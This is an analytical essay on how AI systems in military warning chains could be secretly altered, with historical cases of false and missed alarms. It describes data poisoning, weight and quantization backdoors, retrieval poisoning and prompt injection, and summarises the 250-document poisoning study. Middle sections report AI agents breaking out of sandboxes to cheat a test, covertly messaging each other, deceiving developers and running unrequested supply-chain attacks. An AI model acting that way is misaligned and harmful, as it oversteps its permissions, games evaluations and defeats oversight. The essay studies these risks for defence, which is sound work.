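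Fine-tuning adapts the base model with a smaller, more specialised dataset. The attacker needs access to that dataset, which is harder to get, but then has to guess less about what the model will learn from. Sometimes several organisations train a shared model, each on its own data, and exchange only the changes to the weights. This might appeal to allies who do not want to share raw intelligence. Abbasi and colleagues describe experiments in which one malicious participant planted a backdoor in the shared model. The others could inspect only that participant's changes to the weights, because it never shared its data.

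A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who can write to the file can change what the model does. In 2023, researchers altered the weights of a face-recognition model so that it made mistakes only about particular people. In other experiments, changing a single bit was enough to change a model's behavior. Inspecting the training data would not reveal such changes. A checksum would reveal any edit to the stored file if someone recorded the original value and compares it with the current one, but it would not detect a bit changed in the computer's memory while the model is running.

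Small devices such as drones often need a compressed version of the model. Compression may round each weight from 32 bits to 8, which leaves only 256 possible values. Each rounding error is tiny, but an attacker who chooses the original weights carefully can make the errors add up to a backdoor. Researchers have built models that behave normally until they are compressed, so testers who examined only the full-precision version would miss the backdoor.

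### Software updates and retrieved documents

An attacker can use an update to replace the model, its settings or the software around it. This requires either access to the supplier's development or delivery system, or a way to make the user's computer accept a substitute. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Computers that installed the test version of PyTorch could download the malicious package automatically. It stole usernames and files and did not alter any model, but attackers could have used the same route to alter one.

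Installation records and digital signatures can show which update arrived and who signed it. They help much less if the attacker was inside the supplier's systems, because the supplier will have signed the altered update as usual. Smith and Ingram describe weaknesses in the system used to build TensorFlow, another toolkit, that would have let an attacker create malicious releases. TensorFlow's developers have since fixed many of its problems.

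Attackers can manipulate a language model that retrieves documents long after its training. An attacker who can guess an analyst's question can write a passage close enough in meaning for the system to retrieve it, and publish it somewhere the system collects from. This requires no access to the model, and sometimes none to the network. A retrieved document can also contain instructions that the model follows. Smith and Ingram mention a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant through which such documents could have leaked data.

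The planted passage stays in the document store, so an analyst who opens the sources can read it, but it may look like any other report. Its influence can end as soon as the question changes. A backdoor in the weights is much harder to read, and it affects every analyst who uses the model.

### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. Very large models therefore seemed relatively safe, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

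The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random words and word fragments. The team wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

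They measured the effect by perplexity, which is how improbable the generated text was. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The effect therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

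Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of learning steps on poisoned examples. It also seems to matter that clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn the response.

Other experiments in the study gave similar results. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded. Thousands more training steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In another, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

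An attacker can easily place a few hundred documents on the public web, but getting them into a particular model's training data is harder because developers filter and select their text. Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker had managed it. Nicholas Carlini and others, whom they cite, had earlier estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that ends up in training data. That makes the assumption plausible, though later filters might still remove the poisoned text.

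This experiment differs considerably from an attack on a military model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour that any analyst would notice, whereas a useful military backdoor would have to produce a believable wrong assessment in the right situation. The study did not test whether that takes more documents. It also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and earlier findings on that question are mixed. The largest model in the study was small by current standards. The study covered only language models, so it provides no figure for a radar classifier trained on a closed collection of sensor data.

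The study matters most for the language tools in systems such as Maven, because these tools build on commercial models trained on web data. It removes one reason to trust those models, the belief that their training data is too large to poison. It does not show that an attacker could make such a model misjudge a mobilisation.

### Is ordinary intrusion easier?

Smith and Ingram argue that a cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one. An attacker with access to the computers doesn't need to calculate adversarial patterns. If a threat-assessment system has an alarm threshold of 0.5, the attacker can change that one number in a settings file to 0.9, and objects that score in between will no longer trigger an alarm. The attacker could also replace the model file, distort the data on its way to the model, or flood the crew with false alarms.

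Their argument assumes that the attacker already has this access, and getting it may be the hardest part of the operation on a classified network. Their paper is a survey with mostly civilian examples, and it does not compare how often the two approaches succeed. The reasoning is still convincing if the attacker does get in. However, ordinary intrusion tends to leave evidence, such as login records, unfamiliar files and a checksum that no longer matches. Poisoned training data can leave the defender's own network untouched, so an attacker who cares more about secrecy than effort may prefer it.

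Intrusion is becoming cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, attacked a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Both gained administrative control of the research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

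AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond to an intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The British cyber-security agency NCSC, which had helped review the network's design, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The models also began with a connection to the network, whereas an outsider would not normally have a connection to an isolated military network. The result suggests that the work after that first connection takes fewer resources than previously estimated, but it provides little evidence about how an attacker would get the connection.

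### Who could make the change?

A foreign state has the clearest motive. It can spend years on the operation and knows which of its own aircraft or messages it wants a rival to misjudge. Without inside access, it can still alter public data, open models and the appearance of its own equipment. Its main weakness is that it may not know which data the rival will use and may be unable to test the finished model. As a result, its planners may be unable to tell a failed operation from one that is still waiting for its trigger.

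An insider has that missing knowledge. Someone who labels images or maintains the model can see which examples the developers use and test whether a change works. But an insider usually controls only one part of the process, and access records may identify them. A state and an insider can make up for each other's weaknesses, so recruiting one person in the right job might help a state more than planting a large amount of data.

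Suppliers have the widest legitimate access, since they may provide the base model, the fine-tuning and every update. A large supplier is unlikely to sabotage a customer deliberately, because it would be risking its entire business. The greater danger is that somebody else breaks into the supplier and uses its access. One intrusion could then affect every customer that accepts an altered update.

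An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, could also alter a system without anyone asking it to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environments and into Hugging Face's systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the agents' intrusion. A main reason for it was that they were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills by finding answers online. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and shared what they had discovered, including stolen access.

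Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited the software that processes uploaded data. The company did not yet know who was behind it. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The agents had obtained credentials that let them write to Hugging Face accounts, which gave them at least some of the access they would have needed to alter models in the AI supply chain. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it checked its own published software and found it clean. OpenAI later reported that some agents had leaked private test data by copying it into a public dataset, but no altered model file has been found. The agents wanted test answers, and changing other people's models would not have helped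 them get any.

AISI has tested more directly whether agents would attack a supply chain. In simulations it published on 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used false accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put harmful code into simulated open-source projects. It still carried out attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that these targets were off limits.

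AISI ran the tests without the safeguards that normally block such activity. It says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The model often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its own judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The percentages therefore apply to this set-up and don't predict how often a released model would do the same.

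One attempt also took place outside a simulation. In late July, agents in AISI's evaluations took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet over 122 attempts at two tasks, according to the institute's technical paper, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to use a real open-source project for a supply-chain attack. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

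In all these cases the agents were working on tasks that people had given them, and none was trying to distort a model's judgement. The nearest military equivalent, still hypothetical, would be a coding agent that has to improve a threat classifier's test score and does so by changing the test data or the alarm threshold. Because this requires no hostile motive, the threat of retaliation, which might restrain a foreign state, would not prevent it.

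None of these incidents is known to have involved a military system. The closest to a government target was Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into it. The cases of malicious models and software packages were also civilian. The lack of known military cases is only weak evidence that military models have not been altered, because a force that found a backdoor in its warning software would have good reason to keep it secret.

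## How could an altered system leave a force passive?

An altered system could make a force passive, meaning that it fails to respond to a real threat, in four ways. It could fail to detect the attacker, so the display shows an empty sky. It could detect the attacker but label it harmless, for example by marking a bomber as an airliner. It could recognise the threat but rank it below so many other items that nobody reaches it in time. Or it could raise so many false alarms that the crew stops acting on the true ones.

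Missed detection, mislabelling and low ranking all result from a score that is too low, so the mathematics of signal detection theory covers all three. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1940s and 1950s, partly to work out how well radar operators could pick out faint echoes.

### Pushing an attack below the threshold

The theory assumes that every event gets a score, and that the scores of attacks and harmless events overlap. Suppose the scores of harmless events follow N(0,1), a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attacks follow N(3,1), so they usually score higher, and the alarm threshold is 2. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

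detection rate = 1 − Φ(2 − 3) ≈ 84%

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(2 − 0) ≈ 2.3%

Now suppose an alteration lowers the scores of attacks by two points, to N(1,1), and leaves harmless events alone:

detection rate = 1 − Φ(2 − 1) ≈ 16%

The system now misses about five attacks in six, up from about one in six, while its false-alarm rate is still 2.3%. The threshold would have to drop to 0 for the system to report 84% of attacks again, but half of all harmless events would then raise an alarm.

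The score's meaning depends on the stage of the pipeline. In detection, it is the strength of an echo, and an altered filter could suppress a bomber's echo as if it came from a flock of birds. The crew would then see no track to question. In classification, the score is the model's confidence that an aircraft is hostile. A mislabelled bomber still appears on the display, where an officer might notice that the "airliner" is far from any air route or ignores radio calls. Mislabelling is therefore somewhat riskier for the attacker than suppressing the echo.

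Ranking often has no fixed threshold, because the cut-off depends on how much the staff can read. Suppose analysts open the top 100 of 10,000 reports each day. With the same bell curves, a report needs a score of about 2.3 to make the list, and a report of a real attack has a 75% chance of doing so. If an alteration lowers the scores of real attack reports by two points, that chance falls to 9%. An adversary who cannot alter the model could instead plant 100 false reports that each score 4. These would fill the list and cut the real report's chance to 16%. But the analysts would open a hundred false reports in one day, and they might well ask where the reports came from.

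### What peacetime monitoring shows

Real attacks are rare, so people monitoring the system in peacetime see almost only harmless events, which the system handles as it did before the alteration. Out of 10,000 events a day, about 230 raise false alarms both before and after the alteration, and chance alone typically changes the daily count by about 15. If one of the 10,000 events were a real attack, the alteration would reduce the expected number of alarms by 0.68, which is too small a change to notice in the daily figures.

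Editing the threshold in a settings file is a cruder change and would be easier to spot. Raising it from 2 to 4 also cuts detection to 16%, but it reduces false alarms from about 230 a day to one every three days. The crew would probably notice that drop, which would not occur if an intruder changed only the attack scores.

Testers can also feed simulated attacks into the system. If the alteration affects every attack, 20 simulated attacks would produce about three alarms instead of 17, and the testers would know something was wrong. If the alteration is a backdoor, the simulated attacks will probably lack the trigger, so the test would still produce about 17 alarms and the monitoring data can look normal until the first real attack.

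### Alarms that nobody believes

In the cry-wolf effect, people who have seen repeated false alarms tend to respond to later alarms less often or more slowly. The system may still score attacks correctly, but its users demand more evidence before they act.

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested this in a 1995 laboratory experiment. Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. If a warning crew behaved like this, a system that detected 84% of attacks would lead to a response to 63% of attacks when three-quarters of its alarms were true, but to only 21% when a quarter were, which is almost as bad as the altered model's 16% detection rate.

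A warning crew has much more at stake than laboratory volunteers. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. The same year, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts in American air traffic control, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

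The difference may be that controllers can see the traffic for themselves, while most people under a tornado warning cannot see the tornado. If so, the cry-wolf effect would be most dangerous for crews who depend entirely on the system to know what is happening. Missile-warning crews are closer to this situation than air traffic controllers are.

An adversary could produce the effect by lowering the system's threshold. In the example, lowering it from 2 to 1 raises detection from 84% to 98%, but it also raises false alarms from about 230 to about 1,600 a day. A test that counted only misses would record the change as an improvement. The adversary could also trigger false alarms without altering the system, by using spoofed signals or real military movements.

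### Egypt's exercises before the October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 and achieved almost complete surprise. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had been threatening war for years. He called 1971 the year of decision but did not attack. By 1973, Israeli intelligence saw him as "a case of crying wolf", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*.

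His army's movements had a similar effect. The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) recounts that Egypt held exercises near the Suez Canal from May to August. Israel prepared for battle each time, but relaxed as the exercises became routine. In September Egypt prepared another exercise and called up reservists, which worried the Israelis again. On 4 October Egypt began sending the reservists home and granting leave, and two days later it attacked.

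The military evidence was much stronger in October than it had been in the spring. An unattributed essay excerpted on Hypothesis, a website for annotating documents, reports 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward on the Golan, up from 250 during a war scare in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. In the same account, an intelligence officer reassured the prime minister by reminding her that his service had been right to dismiss the May scare. The excerpt is a weak source for exact figures. If the account is right, the false alarm in May wore down Israel's patience and also raised the standing of the people who had dismissed it, who were then wrong in October.

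Historians also offer a rival explanation, which is that Israeli intelligence relied on an assumption known as "the concept". Brookings' *The fog of certainty* describes this as the belief that the Arab states could not win a war with the forces they had and would therefore not start one. On this view, analysts would have explained the build-up away even if Egypt had never held an exercise. Cohen and Davis (2012) make a related argument in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, that American intelligence had plenty of evidence of an attack but trusted Israel's military superiority to prevent one. Fatigue seems a poor explanation for the American mistake, because the United States had not spent the summer preparing for battle at each Egyptian exercise. But the American case is not independent evidence, because the United States largely followed Israeli assessments, according to The Cairo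 Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*.

Both explanations can be partly true. Each false alarm seemed to confirm the concept, and the concept made the next alarm easier to dismiss. The exercises probably contributed to the surprise, but it is hard to say how much they mattered by themselves.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* discusses the work of the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who argues that Israeli leaders felt safe because they had a secret technical system for collecting intelligence. The essay on Hypothesis adds that military intelligence chose not to activate some of its most sensitive listening systems. The leaders may therefore have been reassured by the silence of a sensor that was switched off. On the day before the war, five of the six senior military-intelligence analysts for Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The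 leaders did not know this because they received a single official estimate, which hid the disagreement much as a fused threat score would.

In 1973, Israeli observers saw real Egyptian troop movements, and no covert alteration took place. The case therefore shows that an adversary can wear down a working warning system without tampering with it. The Intercept (2023) cites a news report that Israeli intelligence again mistook attack preparations for an exercise before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

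### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Attackers have built software that shows operators a false normal picture, though in an industrial plant rather than a warning centre. The software, Stuxnet, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports have long attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it. The plant used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, connected in groups of 164 called cascades.

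The oldest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007 and attacked the plant's valves. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reconstructs how it worked. The code placed itself between the sensors and the controller that ran the valves. It waited, typically for about a month, until the plant was running steadily, and recorded the sensor readings. It then fed those recordings to the controller while it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges in up to six cascades, which would raise the gas pressure.

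The recording lasted 21 seconds and repeated in a loop, according to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). It reached the automatic alarm routines as well as the control-room screens, so the plant would have looked normal to both software and people. The looped readings were genuine, "not fiction but realistic footage" in the words of The Langner Group's *Recording input values for playback* (2010), so a check for implausible values would have found none. The attack was also restrained enough that it could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operator became suspicious, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

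The evidence for this mechanism is strong, because Symantec and Langner each reverse-engineered the code and The Langner Group found that their results basically matched, except on the purpose of one set of valves. There is much weaker evidence that it deceived anyone. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether this version succeeded, and Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected.

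Unlike this early version, the later one that made Stuxnet famous in 2010 attacked the speed of the centrifuges and did not replay recorded readings, as Langner explains. Popular accounts often combine the two. Communications of the ACM, for example, credits the replay with keeping operators unaware of the damage. The later version still contained the earlier attack code, but Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reports that this code was unfinished and never ran. Instead, the later version suspended the normal control program, so a screen that showed the speed would have kept showing the last normal value. It also slowed whole cascades from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120, a change that Langner thinks staff could have heard if they had taken off their ear protection.

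The best evidence of damage comes from the period of this later version. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, a problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*. This damage does not show that the replay worked. Up to 10% of the plant's centrifuges failed each year anyway, which would have made sabotage harder to recognise.

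A looped recording would also be easier to notice in an air-defence centre than in a factory. In a plant that runs steadily, one 21-second stretch looks much like the next, but on a radar display every airliner would jump back to its starting point about three times a minute. An attacker would instead have to recognise a single track as it appears and remove it from the live picture. An altered classifier could do this because it is already built to recognise aircraft.

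### Syria's radars in 2007

The most often cited military case is less certain than Stuxnet. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor under construction in eastern Syria. Israel's military confirmed the strike in 2018, as WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018) reported. The aircraft were not stealthy and Syria had extensive air defences, so within weeks people began trying to explain how they had reached the target.

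The claim of deception goes back to ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007). In it, unnamed industry and retired military officials suggested that Israel had used something like Suter, an American system that sends data into enemy antennas. Its operators could reportedly see what the enemy's sensors detected, insert false targets, and turn the sensors so that they missed approaching aircraft. According to the article, the mix of techniques used in the raid was not known.

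In November, a more detailed account by Fulghum, Wall and Butler (2007), *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess*, cited American intelligence analysts who said that Israel first attacked a radar site near the Turkish border, apparently with electronic means and precision bombs. Almost immediately, they said, the entire Syrian radar system "went off the air" for a period that included the raid. The analysts also described ordinary jamming and intrusion into Syrian networks. If this is right, Syrian crews saw their radars fail rather than show a normal sky, so the case would be closer to open jamming than to covert alteration.

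Other accounts are even less consistent with the idea that the defences were fully deceived. RUSI's *Israeli Attack on Syria* says one of the few certain facts is that Syrian air defences engaged the Israeli aircraft, while Fulghum and colleagues write that the defences neither engaged nor detected them. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, quotes an account in which "standard electronic scrambling tools" blinded the Syrians. A retired official told Fulghum and colleagues that Syria had kept the site so secret that it had assigned too few air defences to protect it. That would have made the attack easier whatever the radars showed.

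International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)* relies largely on press reports and repeats the stories of both a crashed radar network and misleading data. The National (2024) still wrote only that Israel "is thought to have used" a cyber attack. The strike is proven and some form of electronic attack is likely, but the false normal picture remains a claim by unnamed officials, with no published technical evidence to support it.

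### Would a large attack give itself away?

A sceptic could reply that a force has many ways of noticing a large attack. An invasion needs fuel, ammunition, field hospitals and weeks of road and rail traffic. Satellites photograph these preparations, spies and diplomats report them, and soldiers write home about them. An adversary who has altered one model still has to hide the preparations from all these other sources.

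This is a good reason to doubt that a single backdoor could conceal an invasion. But evidence only helps if someone believes it. In 1973 the build-up was in plain view, but analysts had an innocent explanation for whatever they saw, so more sources would not necessarily have helped. An altered system that kept rating the danger as low could make such an explanation more convincing.

The sources may also be less separate than they look. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, points out that human analysts and AI systems increasingly rely on the same public sources, so both may reason from the same corrupted material. If a satellite image, an intercepted call and a radar track all reach the commander through one fused display, altering the display or the ranking affects all three. A second sensor that confirms the threat helps only if its report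 can reach the commander by another path.

The sceptic's reply is weakest when time is short. Let W be the time between the first sign of an attack and its impact, C the time another source needs to reach the commander with a correction, and R the time the force needs to respond. The other source can help only if:

C + R < W

When an army mobilises, W is measured in weeks, and even a slow source such as a spy can report in time. For the unidentified aircraft in the earlier example, W is ten minutes. If the defenders need four minutes to respond, a correction has to arrive within six. A radio call from a patrol boat might arrive in time, but a satellite image that somebody has to order and interpret probably would not. For the missile, W is 90 seconds, and only another automatic sensor could help.

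Repeating a measurement with the same system is a weak check, because a model that misreads one radar sweep is likely to misread the next. RAND makes a similar point about neighbouring video frames in its tracking argument.

The attacker also does not have to keep the secret for long. If the target is an airfield or a command post, a delay of a few minutes can be enough, even if everybody knows about the attack afterwards. Forces on constant alert can strike with little visible preparation, so the slower sources may have nothing to report beforehand. For nuclear missiles, W may then be no longer than the flight time. This is about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and can be much less for one launched from a nearby submarine.

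## How could an altered system raise a false alarm?

The kinds of alterations that hide an attack can also create a false alarm, for example by inserting a track where there is no aircraft. But an adversary who wants a force to act on the alarm also needs people to believe it. Missile-warning crews expect false indications and deal with them every day, so the adversary has to make the planted alarm look better supported than the usual ones, mostly by making several sources seem to agree.

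### Why most attack warnings are false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. Let p be the probability of an attack in a given period, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

P(attack | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000, d is 99% and f is 0.1%. These values are illustrative, because nobody can measure the probability of a nuclear attack and governments do not publish the error rates of their warning systems. If a period is one day, this value of p means one attack about every 270 years.

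In 100 million such periods, about 1,000 would contain an attack, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in about 100,000 of the quiet periods. Only 990 of the roughly 101,000 alarms would be real, so a single alarm implies about a 1% chance of attack.

A second sensor with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Both sensors raise an alarm in 980 of the 1,000 attacks and in only about 100 quiet periods. The chance that a joint alarm signals a real attack is therefore 980 in 1,080, or about 91%.

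But if an adversary plants a signal that reaches both sensors in 1 period in 10,000, this adds 10,000 false double alarms. The chance that a double alarm is real then falls to 980 in 11,080, or about 9%, even though the sensors are as accurate as before.

Adding more sensors does not help if the planted signal reaches them all. With m as the probability of a planted signal, the chance of a real attack can hardly rise above:

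p / (p + m)

In the example, the chance of an attack is 1 in 11, or 9%, whether there are three sensors or thirty. It rises to 99% if a third sensor that the adversary cannot reach also raises an alarm, and falls to 0.1% if that sensor stays silent.

The adversary also chooses when to plant a false signal. In a crisis, officers have good reason to think an attack more likely, say 1 in 1,000. If they change only that estimate, a double alarm again seems 91% likely to be real. But a planted signal may also be most useful to somebody during a crisis. If the probability of a planted signal also rises a hundredfold, the chance that the double alarm is real is still about 9%.

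### How often the alarm went off

The best public figures on real warnings are more than 40 years old. They come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, which two American senators wrote after several false alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers at US warning centres held 3,703 routine conferences about possible launches, mostly because a sensor had picked up something that was not a threat. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events, none of them an attack, led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The next level, a conference that includes the president, had never taken place.

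Two of the four events began with real objects. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one seemed to be on an unusual path. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo by a White House military aide, records that the radar reported a launch "with high confidence" and predicted that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Only one of the three west-coast radars had reported it. The system that makes such an error also produces the confidence label, so the label does not protect against the error.

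The American system protected against false alarms mainly by using two different physical effects. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A heat source mistaken for a missile will rarely also produce a radar track on the right path a few minutes later. But the two checks may no longer be independent if data from both sensors passes through the same computer. The other two events began inside the computer network.

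### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had got into the live display, and the system automatically sent it to other command centres. In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives a total of 1,400 missiles.

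Doubts arose within about a minute. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received both NORAD's processed data and some data directly from the sensors, and the two did not match. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles. Brown wrote that officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

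Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. But Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown wrote closer to the event, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

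The scenario may have imitated more than one kind of sensor. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, describes artificial launch messages from both radars and satellites. If he is right, NORAD's computer showed matching warnings from both, and to an officer who saw only its combined picture, each would have seemed to confirm the other. Data taken directly from the sensors exposed the error. Smith's article, which the military published decades later, also says that command centres notified the president. Archival documents contradict this, so his account should be read with some caution.

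Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Nothing in the documents suggests sabotage, but it would be hard to rule out without reproducing the failure.

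Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. Afterward, the military built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs. GAO, Congress's audit office, expected the facility to prevent a repeat.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

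In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May, and that a backup centre in Maryland had shown 9,000 at nearly the same time. Random twos do not explain the 9,000. Nobody did more than start a technical investigation.

On 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

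NORAD's own display stayed clear throughout because the data reached it by another route. Its officers could tell callers that there was no attack, but they could not see what their own system was sending out. Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts had recognised the error because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were receiving very different numbers.

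According to Brown, the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Even so, the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first display. The conference had started the procedure for launching an airborne command post in the Pacific, and nobody stopped it in time. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

On 6 June the error returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. Technicians had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not do so immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown, who had called the warning system fundamentally sound in November, told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". He also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

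In a well-known story from one of these two alarms, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account, which takes the story from the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates it to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June somewhat better, since SAC's screen in June showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 more. On either date, the correction came from sensors that the fault had not affected.

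### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 started with a sensor error. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

The evidence for what happened that night is weaker than for the American cases because it comes mainly from recollections that appeared from the 1990s onwards, especially Petrov's own interviews, rather than from documents written at the time. Petrov said that the system gave its warning the highest level of reliability. He doubted it because five missiles seemed far too few for a surprise attack and because he did not fully trust the new system. Staff who examined the satellite's images could not see a missile. Petrov told The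 Washington Post in 1999 that he had decided after about five minutes, though he later admitted that he had not been certain. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so this evidence came several minutes after his decision.

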